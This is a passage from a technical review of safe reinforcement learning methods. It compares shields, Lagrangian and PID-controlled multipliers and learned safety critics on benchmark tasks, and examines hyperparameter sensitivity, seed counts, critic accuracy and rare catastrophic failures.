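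PPO-Lagrangian and CPO did much worse, with returns of 80 and 342 and about as many violations as plain DreamerV3. This is weak evidence against Lagrangian methods, because PPO-Lagrangian and CPO do not learn a world model. Under another safety rule, even plain DreamerV3 had a higher return and only about a fifth as many violations as either of them. The comparison with the augmented Lagrangian is more informative because that method also uses DreamerV3.

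### A guarantee that depends on calibration

Checking actions with simulated futures becomes expensive when the allowed risk is very small. If K futures contain no violation, they show with confidence 1 − δ that the risk is below ε, provided that

K ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − ε)) + 1

To confirm a risk of 0.01% with 99% confidence, the shield would have to simulate about 46,000 futures (K) for every action. AMBS simulates 512, so the smallest risk it could confirm in this way is about 0.9%. Both figures also assume that the model is right.

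*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the sampling with a formula. The agent learns a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of error, which is wide where the agent has little data. To check an action, the shield assumes that a simple backup controller takes over afterwards. It then calculates the region where the system will almost certainly be at each of the next steps (20 by default). The action passes if all these regions are safe and the last one lies in a set of states that the backup controller never leaves.

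In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the pole may lean by at most 0.2095 radians, or 12 degrees. Suppose the model predicts a lean of 0.15 radians with a standard deviation of 0.01. The default margin is 3.82 standard deviations, so the region extends to 0.15 + 3.82 × 0.01 = 0.188, which is within the limit. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the region would extend to 0.226, and the backup controller would take over. The shield therefore allows more as the agent collects data and the standard deviation shrinks. A larger margin makes the shield stricter without adding computing time.

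At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every episode on all ten tasks, with five runs each. CPO achieved this on two tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on one. But the guarantee applies only once the model is calibrated, meaning its errors stay within its margins. Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations before that point, but not how many. The algorithm also starts with random experience, which, like the recorded failures in Recovery RL, can include violations that the final safety figures leave out.

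The method also needs more prior knowledge than a safety critic. Goodall and Belardinelli treated the dynamics as unknown during learning, but they calculated the backup controllers from the tasks' equations of motion or, for the most complex robot, from the simulator. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair to CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which had no such knowledge.

The formula also assumes that the possible future states follow a bell curve, which was only approximately true. In one of the obstacle tasks, a statistical test rejected this assumption from the twelfth of the 20 predicted steps onwards. The practical effect was probably small, because a test with 5,000 samples detects even slight deviations and the agent stayed safe anyway. The effect could be larger for very small risks, since they depend on the extreme ends of the curve.

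Such a shield kept the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, perfectly safe, but it intervened on every step because the backup controller could keep the robot upright in only a very small set of states. The task policy never acted, and the robot earned exactly 1,000, the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps. CPO earned 1,005 and was safe in 97.6% of episodes. A learned recovery policy like the one in Recovery RL doesn't need such a set of states, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that learned backup controllers may be necessary to extend the method to complex robots.

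### Indirect comparisons with Recovery RL and CSC

Neither the Gaussian process experiments nor those on Safety Gym include a method like Recovery RL or CSC. Connecting the results through the Lagrangian methods gives contradictory answers. On PointGoal1, AMBS had a violation rate 65% lower than the augmented Lagrangian's. In Linrui Zhang and colleagues' rerun of Safety Gym's Goal task, Recovery RL had a cost rate about 50% higher than a Lagrangian method's. Together, these two results suggest that AMBS is safer than Recovery RL.

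Xiao Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. When Recovery RL had recorded failures to learn from, it had 93% fewer failures on PointGoal1 than WCSAC, the Lagrangian method they compared it with, but it also earned very little reward. Neither inference is reliable, because each of the three experiments used a different Lagrangian method. The setups also differed, since AMBS learned from images and Xiao Zhang and colleagues ended each episode at the first unsafe step.

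The closest test of CSC against a shield is the comparison of SPICE with CSC-MBPO, the reconstruction of CSC. SPICE did better, but its inventors ran the test. SMBPO's success against Recovery RL is not evidence for shields, because SMBPO trains the agent in its learned model and does not check actions before the agent takes them.

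## How much do the results depend on hyperparameters and random seeds?

Reward depends heavily on hyperparameters. The final cost of most Lagrangian methods depends on them much less, although violations during training can still vary widely. Recovery RL seems to need less tuning than penalty-based methods, but the evidence comes from a single task. Many early experiments used only three or four seeds, which is enough to detect large differences between methods but not to measure them accurately.

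### The settings each method needs

| Method | Safety settings | What a poor choice does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lagrangian | starting value and learning rate of the multiplier | too high: little reward; too low: violations |
| Lagrangian with PID control | three gains (explained below) | too high: an erratic multiplier; too low: a slow one |
| SQRL, Recovery RL | danger threshold and danger discount | low threshold or high discount: constant intervention; the reverse: late warnings |
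| CSC | allowed failure probability χ and weight α of the overestimate | strict χ or high α: hardly any action passes the filter |
| Shield that predicts future states | horizon and risk tolerance | short horizon: late intervention; strict tolerance: little freedom to act |

OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* warns that users usually have to set the multiplier's starting value and learning rate by hand and often struggle to balance reward and safety. A shield's tolerance is easier to choose in principle because it is a probability that a designer can take from the safety requirements, while a multiplier has no such meaning outside the training program.

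All these methods also inherit the settings of the algorithm they build on, such as PPO's learning rate. Safety researchers often tune only the settings in the table.

### Recovery RL's sweep

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested how sensitive Recovery RL is to its hyperparameters on Object Extraction, the task of lifting a block without toppling its neighbours. They varied the danger discount and threshold for the model-based version of Recovery RL. For Lagrangian relaxation, RCPO and the fixed reward penalty, they varied the penalty weight. They ran each setting ten times. The results of the other three methods changed considerably with the penalty weight. For a given discount, Recovery RL had relatively few failures over a range of thresholds and still completed the task.

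The discount factor affects how early recovery starts more than the threshold does. The table shows how many steps before an otherwise certain failure the recovery policy takes over.

| Danger discount | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 27 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 188 | 137 | 104 |

Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35 on this task, which gives six steps of warning. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 less than doubles the warning, while raising the discount to 0.99 extends it to 104 steps. Recovery RL can work with a poor threshold and still fail with a poor discount, so the sweep does not conflict with its poor results in Linrui Zhang and colleagues' rerun, which used a discount of 0.99 for every task.

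The best settings for the other tasks also suggest that penalties are harder to tune. Across all seven tasks, including the surgical robot task, Recovery RL's best discounts ranged from 0.5 to 0.85 and its best thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35, while the best starting multiplier for Lagrangian relaxation ranged from 10 to 5,000.

Much of that range may come from the scale of the reward. In Navigation 1, the reward on each step is minus the distance to the goal, which starts at about 50. In Object Extraction, it is −1 until the robot has lifted the block. A penalty has to be large enough relative to the reward to influence the policy, so a larger multiplier would be expected in Navigation 1, where the best was 5,000, than in Object Extraction, where it was 50. A danger threshold needs no such adjustment, because it applies to a number between 0 and 1 whatever the reward is. This is a practical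 advantage of Recovery RL that doesn't depend on the sweep.

The sweep is weaker evidence because it covers only one task, and the paper that introduced Recovery RL chose the range for each hyperparameter. Thresholds and penalty weights have no common scale, so a method can look robust because its range was narrow. The competing methods also used the danger discount and threshold tuned for the model-free version of Recovery RL (0.75 and 0.25), while the more successful model-based version had its own. Lagrangian relaxation and RCPO might have been less sensitive to the penalty weight with a critic tuned for them. This objection does not apply to the fixed reward penalty, which uses no critic.

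### Damping the multiplier

A Lagrangian method's multiplier oscillates because it adds up past excess cost and therefore peaks only when the cost is back at the limit. Stooke and colleagues showed that this is what engineers call integral control, and added the two other parts of a standard PID controller:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit, and I is the running sum of Δ, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. If K_P and K_D are zero, the formula gives the ordinary Lagrangian method, with K_I as the multiplier's learning rate.

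In the following example, the limit is 25, K_I is 0.01 and the cost is falling. The last column includes a proportional term with K_P = 0.02.

| Cost | Sum of excess (I) | Multiplier, integral only | Multiplier, proportional and integral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 40 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 45 | 60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The ordinary multiplier is still rising when the cost has fallen almost to the limit, and it has hardly dropped by the time the cost reaches 20. With the proportional term, the multiplier peaks and falls with the cost. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost even below the limit, so it can prevent an overshoot.

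Stooke and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate on four Safety Gym tasks, with four runs per setting. The clearest example is DoggoGoal2 with a limit of 50. With integral control alone, which is the ordinary method, a higher learning rate made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also reduced the return. A Button task with the same robot showed why. The multiplier jumped between its extremes and left the agent little chance to learn from the reward. Users of the ordinary method therefore have to choose between violations and low reward.

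Adding the proportional part largely removed that choice. On DoggoGoal2, most of the oscillations disappeared at learning rates above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high at rates below 0.1, so a thousandfold range of rates worked well. The total excess cost during training fell on all four tasks at learning rates below 0.1. Each setting had only four runs, but the same pattern across many settings and four tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

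With PID control, the results still depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the Lagrange multiplier and all three gains must also be 10 times as large. On PointGoal1, Stooke and colleagues found that making rewards 10 times larger or smaller changed training dramatically. They corrected this by rescaling the cost part of each policy update to the same size as the reward part. Training then ran almost identically over a hundredfold range of reward scales. A similar correction might have narrowed the range of multipliers that Lagrangian relaxation needed in the Recovery RL experiments.

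### Learned against fixed multipliers

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured what automatic adjustment of the multiplier achieves. They trained PPO with fixed multipliers on level 1 of the Circle, Goal, Button and Push tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, using the Point robot. For each task, they tried 25 multiplier values with ten seeds each and identified the value at which the final cost met the limit of 25.

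That multiplier value differed between tasks and followed no simple rule. It rose with task difficulty over the first three tasks but dropped for Push, the hardest. Returns fell when the multiplier exceeded it. This supports Ray and colleagues' original objection to fixed penalties, that a designer cannot know the right penalty in advance.

The automatically adjusted multiplier did as well as the best fixed one on Circle and Goal, and achieved a higher return on Button and Push. It started close to zero, so the agent learned to collect reward before it learned to reduce violations, while the agent with the fixed multiplier was more cautious from the start. A good fixed multiplier may therefore be safer if violations during training matter. But finding one took 250 training runs per task, and outside a simulator those runs would probably have caused far more damage than the fixed multiplier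 could prevent.

Spoor and colleagues also compared the ordinary update with proportional-integral control, using six seeds. The table shows the share of steps on which the cost exceeded the limit, counted from when the cost first fell to the limit.

| Task | Ordinary update | Proportional-integral control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | never reached the limit |
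| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The multiplier was steadier with the PID controller on all four tasks, but violations fell clearly on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control makes stability depend on the choice of gains rather than solving the problem.

Their experiment is better evidence for the part about the gains than for a verdict on PID control. They tested only one setting, with both gains at 0.0001, while the ordinary update had a learning rate of 0.035. By the formulas in their paper, an excess cost of 25 adds only 0.0025 to the multiplier at each update through the controller's running sum. At that rate, the multiplier would need about 400 updates, or 8 million steps, to reach 1. A controller this weak could easily have failed to reduce the cost on Goal even if the method is sound. Stooke and colleagues recommend proportional gains thousands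 of times higher, although the two programs may scale costs differently.

*Saute RL* (2022), which introduced the method behind PPO-Sauté, reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian even after considerable tuning, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for its result. On a Goal task with the Car robot, PID control had a slightly lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7), but one episode in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more, compared with 64 or more for TRPO-Lagrangian. Given its smaller overshoot on CRAX, PID control probably reduces violations during training when its gains suit the task, but the size of the benefit varies a lot.

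### A controller with a moving target

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to try to make the controller less dependent on its gains. ADRC treats everything that affects the cost, including noise and changes in the policy, as one disturbance. A small additional formula estimates the disturbance from recent costs, and the multiplier compensates for it.

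The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit. If the cost starts at 125 and is steady, the limit is 25 and the target's speed setting is 0.1 per update, the target after t updates is

25 + 100·(1 + 0.1t)·e^(−0.1t)

This gives about 99 after 10 updates, 66 after 20 and 29 after 50. The method therefore allows violations early in training by design, to avoid the overshoot that follows a sudden correction.

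On tasks from OmniSafe, the method reduced the share of violations by up to 74%, their size by up to 89% and average cost by up to 67%, though typical improvements are smaller. The paper proves that the disturbance estimate is more accurate than integral control's if one of the gains exceeds a minimum, and argues that knowing this minimum saves users from tuning by trial and error. But the minimum depends on how strongly the disturbance reacts to the cost and to its rate of change. Nobody knows these sensitivities exactly for a neural network in training, so users still have to estimate them or experiment.

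### PPO's own settings

CRAX is fast enough for much broader hyperparameter sweeps, and Tomilin and colleagues ran them on level 1 of Goal, Push and Reach (the task with a two-jointed arm). They changed one setting at a time and used three seeds for each value.

Final costs changed little for PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS. On Goal and Push, these methods exceeded the limit of 25 by more than 1.5 in only one configuration, PPO-PID with a low proportional gain, which had a cost of 28.3. On Reach, a few configurations exceeded the limit by more, with costs up to 32. P3O was less reliable and had a cost of 49.8 on Reach with a low learning rate. PPO-Sauté depended most on its settings. With one value of its budget discount, its cost was between 84 and 102, and with another it met the limit but earned little or no reward.

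This is good evidence that Lagrangian methods do not need careful tuning to end up near the limit. It does not cover violations earlier in training, because the sweeps include only final results. Stooke and colleagues' experiments show that those violations can change greatly with the multiplier's learning rate.

Rewards varied much more, mostly with settings unrelated to safety, such as PPO's clipping setting. At 0.3, an update can usefully multiply an action's probability by 0.7 to 1.3, but at 0.1 only by 0.9 to 1.1. The table shows returns on Push after 300 million steps.

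| Method | Clipping 0.3 | Clipping 0.2 | Clipping 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 74.7 | 81.2 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 75.3 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 66.7 | 82.1 |
| FOCOPS (no clipping) | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

FOCOPS is far ahead of the other three methods with clipping at 0.3, but far behind all of them at 0.1. A larger bonus for random behaviour had a similar effect to narrower clipping, raising the other three methods' returns to between 70 and 75. FOCOPS also improved with a weaker penalty on policy changes, reaching 71.2 after 500 million steps, but the others achieved higher returns in 300 million steps with narrow clipping.

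Tomilin and colleagues used a clipping range of 0.3 in their main comparison, a default from a library tuned for locomotion without safety constraints. Three of FOCOPS's six wins in that comparison were on Push. With narrower clipping, PPO-Lagrangian would probably have won at least level 1, since its cost in the sweep was 24.9. The win count therefore partly reflects which methods the default settings suited.

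Small differences in these sweeps mean little. On Push, PPO-PID with its default settings had a return of 31.4 after 300 million steps in one sweep and 20.8 after 500 million steps in the other. More training should not make a method that much worse, so the drop is most likely due to chance. In the longer sweep, the default value of each gain also did worse than both the higher and the lower value, which is hard to explain except by unlucky seeds. The effect of clipping is about five times as large as these fluctuations, and it appears in three methods.

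The same problem may affect comparisons between safety critics and Lagrangian methods. Thananjeyan and colleagues heavily tuned the penalty weights of the methods they compared with Recovery RL, but ran SAC with the same learning rate and fixed bonus for randomness for every method. Using the same values can still favour the method they suit best. If SAC's settings matter as much as PPO's do on CRAX, changing them could have helped a competing method more than any change to its penalty weight.

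### How many seeds are enough

Tomilin and colleagues also trained all eight of their methods with 20 seeds on level 1 of every task. They then calculated how precisely they could have measured the final return and cost with fewer seeds. They expressed this precision as a 95% confidence interval, a range around the measured average that should contain the true average in 95% of experiments. An interval of 40% extends 40% above and below the measured average.

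| Seeds | Average interval on CRAX | Earlier experiments with this number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 90% | |
| 3 | 40% | the first Safety Gym results, Recovery RL on the surgical robot |
| 4 | roughly 30% (interpolated) | CSC, the PID sweeps |
| 5 | 22% | SMBPO, the reruns with SafeRL-Kit |
| 10 | 5% to 30%, depending on the task | Recovery RL in simulation, the main CRAX results |

These percentages cannot simply be transferred to other tasks, but they give an idea of what the early papers could detect. CSC's reduction in failures of up to 50%, for example, comes from four seeds. If both failure rates in such a comparison are uncertain by 30%, their ratio is uncertain by about 42%:

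√(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42

A measured reduction of 50% is then compatible with a true reduction of 29% to 71%. The advantage is probably real, especially since it appeared on several tasks, but its size is uncertain. An "up to" figure is also likely to be too high, because chance tends to inflate the largest of several noisy results.

With few seeds, it is also hard to show that a setting has no effect. If Bharadhwaj and colleagues also used four seeds when they varied the weight of CSC's overestimate, they could have missed a difference of 30% or 40% in the failure rate.

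The first Safety Gym results used only three seeds, but averaging over 18 tasks makes them more reliable than a three-seed result on a single task. If the errors on different tasks are independent, an interval of 40% per task shrinks to about 9% for the average. The gap in cost rate between CPO and the two Lagrangian methods is far larger than 9%. The two Lagrangian methods differ by only 8%, which is too small to show that PPO-Lagrangian was safer than TRPO-Lagrangian.

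Recovery RL's threefold lead on the surgical robot is based on three runs per method. By the same calculation as for CSC, the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.7. That range may be too narrow if failures were rare. For example, if a run has four failures on average and they occur independently, chance alone makes the count vary by about two, or 50%, from run to run.

An experiment with three seeds can look precise when it is not. On Push and Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30% with 20 seeds because in some runs the agent never learned anything useful. An average of successful and failed runs describes neither, so it helps when researchers show each run separately, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did for the robot.

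## How accurate are the danger estimates that critics learn?

A safety critic's estimates can be badly wrong even when the agent commits few violations, and few experiments have tested the estimates directly. On a simple system with a known safe set, critics trained by SQRL's and CSC's rules were less accurate than a critic trained by a rule from control theory, though that critic had more information to learn from. In most of Recovery RL's experiments, the critic had usually signaled danger before a failure, but the published figures do not show whether it did so early enough to prevent the failure.

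### Low cost as evidence about the critic

A cautious policy or an environment with few hazards can keep the cost low even if the critic is poor. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCAL, a method that learns entirely from recorded data. FOCAL generates several candidate actions, discards those that its critic rates as unsafe, and takes the most rewarding of the rest. Its average cost stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks, which came from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and a driving simulator. This does not show that the critic is accurate. Keswani and colleagues note that the filter reduces violations but does not eliminate them, partly because the critic learns from limited data. FOCAL's training also keeps it close to the recorded actions, and the limits allow an average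 cost of 5 or 10 per episode, so the critic could approve some unsafe actions without pushing the cost over the limit.

A critic can make a false-safe error, approving a dangerous action, or a false-unsafe error, rejecting a harmless one. Overall accuracy combines both kinds of error and can be misleading when danger is rare. If 1% of actions are dangerous, a critic that approves everything is right 99% of the time.

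*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* reports both false alarms and missed falls for a critic that predicts falls. In a test with disturbances on flat ground, the critic was correct about 62% of the time, about as often as SafeFall, an existing fall predictor. It gave more false alarms than SafeFall, but the paper argues that these are safer than missed falls. The comparison used only the last five steps of each episode because SafeFall does not predict further ahead.

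### A particle between two boundaries

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of training a critic on the double integrator, a system whose safe states can be calculated exactly. The system is a particle on a line with position x and velocity v. A controller sets its acceleration between −1 and 1 and must keep x between −1 and 1. A particle moving right needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so it is safe only if x + v²/2 ≤ 1. A particle at the centre is as far from both boundaries as it can be, but at a speed of 1.5 it needs a distance of 1.125 to stop, so it cannot avoid crossing one of them.

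The rule from control theory is based on reachability analysis, which works out the states from which a system can stay safe forever. It trains the critic towards

Q(s,a) = (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·min(l(s), Q(s′,a′))

where l(s) is the distance to the nearest boundary, negative if the particle is outside. SQRL's recursion estimates a discounted chance of failure. This one, with γ close to 1, gives roughly the smallest distance to a boundary that the particle will ever have. A positive value means that the state is safe.

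The table shows the values that perfect critics would output for three particles at the centre if the controller brakes as hard as it can. SQRL's values are for 20 steps per unit of time and a danger discount of 0.9.

| Speed | Can it stop in time? | Reachability value | SQRL value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.4 | yes | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1.5 | no | −0.125 | 0.12 |

In theory, SQRL's threshold here should be 0, because a safe particle under perfect control never fails. But a neural network's outputs are never exactly 0, and in this example an error of a little over 0.1 is enough to confuse a safe state with a doomed one. This probably explains why Chen and colleagues found that SQRL's accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. With SQRL's original discount of 0.7, the last value in the table would be only 0.0008. Chen and colleagues tried both 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.9 worked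 better.

Chen and colleagues scored the critics by AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a critic rates a randomly chosen unsafe state as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three critics learned from the same kind of random behaviour, with five seeds each. The reachability critic scored close to 1, SQRL's rule did reasonably well, and CSC's rule did consistently worse than SQRL's. The order was the same for a simulated car that has to steer into a circle, but there both SQRL's and CSC's rules did poorly. AUROC overstates how useful SQRL's critic would be as a filter, because anyone using it that way still has to choose a threshold, usually without knowing which states are safe.

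CSC's result casts some doubt on the value of its deliberate overestimate of danger. Chen and colleagues tried four weights for the overestimate, from 0.01 to 5, and selected the lowest. With a weight of 0, the rule would be the same as SQRL's. But they kept CSC's original discount of 0.99 while choosing the better of two discounts for SQRL, so the discount may explain part of the gap between the two methods.

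The reachability critic also had the advantage of receiving the distance to the boundary at every step, while the other two learned only from a signal that a failure had occurred. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that many cars already have distance sensors, and that learning from distances is more practical than learning from collisions. This is a good reason to use distances where they are available, but the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the rule itself.

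On two Safety Gym tasks, an agent with a reachability critic had significantly fewer violations than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, with some loss of performance. Chen and colleagues attribute its remaining violations to the network's approximation errors, so a nearly perfect score on a two-dimensional system does not fully transfer to a robot with many sensors.

### Cautious on average

As Chen and colleagues also point out, CSC's loss makes estimates conservative only on average. Suppose a robot spends 95% of its time on open floor and 5% at the top of a staircase.

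| | Share of time | True danger | Critic's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open floor | 95% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Top of the stairs | 5% | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.030 | 0.050 |

On average, the critic overestimates danger by about two thirds, but at the stairs it underestimates danger by a factor of ten. A threshold of 0.1 lets the robot act freely both at the stairs and on the open floor. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that stops the robot at the stairs also stops it on the open floor. Adding the same amount to every estimate would make the critic more conservative on average but wouldn't fix this problem.

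If the critic were a table of values trained on correct targets, CSC's extra term could not cause this error, because it would raise the average estimate for the policy's actions in every state. A neural network, however, shares its parameters between states, and its training loss is an average over the recorded data, so a large error in a rarely visited state adds little to the loss. In the double-integrator experiment, the CSC critic overestimated danger by different amounts in different states, which can rank states in the wrong order of danger.

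### When every state eventually fails

Noise creates a further difficulty. If a random disturbance can push a robot out of the safe region from anywhere, the probability of failing eventually is 1 in every state, and an undiscounted critic cannot distinguish a calm state from a precarious one. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, instead measure how quickly the chance of survival shrinks. After a large number of steps t,

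survival probability ≈ k·φ(s)·ρᵗ

where φ(s) is the relative safety of the starting state, ρ is the rate at which survival declines under the policy, and k is a constant. Suppose k is 1, ρ is 0.99, and two states have φ values of 0.9 and 0.3. The chances of surviving 100 steps are then 33% and 11%, and the chances of surviving 200 steps are 12% and 4%. The ratio stays at 3 to 1, so φ can rank states without a fixed time horizon.

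EigenSafe trains a network to score each recorded state and action so that the score one step later is ρ times the current one and a failure gets 0. A backup policy learns to choose the highest-scoring actions and takes over when the score is too low.

Jang and colleagues also tested EigenSafe's critic on a double integrator, with an added speed limit and weaker acceleration, and compared it with a reachability critic. Without noise, both critics roughly recovered the largest possible safe set. With noise, the reachability critic failed to converge and rated no state as safe. That rating is strictly correct, because noise can push the particle out of bounds from any state, but a safety filter cannot use it. EigenSafe's critic still ranked the states sensibly. The excellent result of Chen and colleagues' reachability critic may therefore depend on the absence of noise in their test.

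Jang and colleagues judged these results from maps of the learned values and did not report error rates. The learned value of ρ without noise was 1.0042, which is an error because a survival rate cannot exceed 1. Over 100 steps, the chance of surviving would grow by 52%. Jang and colleagues list this tendency to overestimate safety as a major limitation, and add that their loss does not treat unfamiliar states as unsafe.

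A later version of the paper compares EigenSafe with plain SAC and with RESPO and EFPPO, two methods based on reachability. In one of the four tasks, a four-legged robot must run with a ball on its back without dropping it. Jang and colleagues measured reward and the number of steps before the first failure, and found that EigenSafe combined the two better than the other methods. They attribute this to a more accurate critic, which is plausible, but they inferred the critic's accuracy from the agents' scores, which also depend on how well each policy learned. The comparison does not include SQRL or CSC.

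### Late warnings and failed escapes

If Recovery RL's robot topples a block, the critic may have allowed the action that caused it or switched to the recovery policy too late. The critic may also have switched in time, but the recovery policy failed. To investigate this, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded whether the recovery policy was in control when a failure occurred. Their supplement gives the results as shares of all failures, without the underlying counts.

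| Task | Recovery policy in control, model-free version | Recovery policy in control, model-based version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Obstacle avoidance on the surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

(The table leaves out the two simplest navigation tasks, where there were almost no failures and the supplement's figures contradict its caption.)

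Every time the surgical robot touched an obstacle, the critic had rated the action safe, and Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic was the weak point. In Object Extraction, the critic had nearly always flagged the action as unsafe before a violation. They find this encouraging because its warnings could be used to call a human supervisor if a recovery policy is hard to learn.

A supervisor would be useful only if the alarm came early enough, and the figures do not show when it came. The supplement attributes late warnings to the recovery policy, so the 98% for Object Extraction includes late warnings as well as failed escapes. With the settings for that task, recovery should start six steps before an otherwise certain failure. If the robot takes ten steps per second, a supervisor has 0.6 seconds to react, and less if the critic warns late.

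The shares also depend on how good the recovery policy is. Suppose a robot gets into 100 dangerous situations and the critic detects 80 of them. The other 20 end in failure. If the recovery policy fails in 24 of the 80, it is in control for 24 of 44 failures, or 55%. If a better recovery policy fails in only 7, it is in control for 7 of 27, or 26%, even though the critic is equally good. The low figure for the model-based version in the task with a moving obstacle may therefore reflect a better recovery policy rather than a worse critic. A critic that rejects every action would score 100%, because the recovery policy would always be in control.

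In simulation, researchers could test whether a failure came from a late warning or from the recovery policy by saving the state in which that policy takes over and searching for actions that would avoid the failure from there. If no such actions exist, the warning came too late; otherwise, the recovery policy failed to take them.

Even then, the critic may be partly to blame, as one of Chen and colleagues' racing experiments shows. They calculated a critic and an emergency controller from a simplified model of a car. With this protection, a SAC agent at first completed nearly 80% of a lap, compared with just over 5% without it. As the agent learned to drive faster, it completed less of the lap. The controller responded to danger by braking fully and steering towards the centre of the track, which made the car spin at high speed. The critic had wrongly rated states as recoverable, even though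 the result looks like a failed escape.

Shithil and Liu avoided part of this ambiguity by using the same recovery policy with every critic they compared. SEVI's lead over the SQRL-style critic is therefore due to its critic and its rule for taking over.

### What a benchmark suite could report

Safety Gym and its successors score the policy's return and cost but don't test the critic. Testing it would require a reference answer for each state. A simulator can provide one by restarting from a saved state many times and counting how often the agent fails. The agent has to follow the policy the critic is supposed to evaluate, since the correct value depends on that policy.

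*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a similar test. It draws about half its starting states from those the critic rates as safe and half from the rest, runs the learned controller from each, and reports both false-safe and false-unsafe errors. It also reports an "effective safe volume", which is 0 if the critic rates no state as safe. All three measures are needed because a critic can avoid false-safe errors by rating every state as unsafe, or false-unsafe errors by rating every state as safe. According to the paper, even a low false-unsafe rate can be misleading, because a weak controller may fail in states from which a better one would escape.

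*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) compares the states that each function marks as safe with a known safe set, then separately tests how well the functions work as filters. In its main example, the learned functions erred on the side of caution and worked well as filters, so learned estimates are not always poor.

For critics that trigger a recovery policy, a suite could also report how often that policy takes over, how many steps before each failure it took over, and whether escape was still possible at that point. Such tests would take little compute in simulation. Running a policy 100 times from each of 1,000 states, for 100 steps each time, takes 10 million steps. That is the length of one Safety Gym training run with the Point robot, or about ten seconds of simulation at the top speed reported for CRAX. Deciding which states to test is harder. If a suite tests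 only states that the trained policy visits, it will miss the critic's errors in states that the policy avoids, and those errors matter as soon as the policy changes.

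## What do the benchmark results not establish about rare catastrophes?

The benchmark results do not establish that a method with fewer violations in simulation would also cause fewer rare catastrophes, meaning failures so severe that even one is too many. That would follow only if the critic had enough failures to learn from, future dangers resembled past ones, average cost tracked the worst outcomes, and the test was large enough to detect a difference. The original experiments with CSC and Recovery RL did not test any of these conditions for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues call the failures in their experiments catastrophic, but these include toppling a block in a simulator, which is neither severe nor rare.

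### Learning from very few failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that "0 failures is impossible" for an agent that learns purely online from a failure signal. That is acceptable when the failure is a robot dropping blocks, but when it is a catastrophe, the critic has to learn from the event it is supposed to prevent.

Methods that don't store past experience, such as PPO-Lagrangian, are worse off because, as Ray and colleagues write, they "must continually experience unsafe events". CSC and Recovery RL store failures and can learn from each one many times, but they still need examples of failure. A Safety Gym training run with the Point robot has 10,000 episodes. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode happens once per run on average, and 37% of runs don't contain it. Even when it does happen, the critic can hardly learn from one example whether the wet floor, the sharp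 turn or the heavy load caused it.

A theorem by Li and colleagues also promises little when danger is rare. They prove that replacing risky actions with recovery actions improves task performance by at least

p·δ·(1 − e) − (a term of the order of e)

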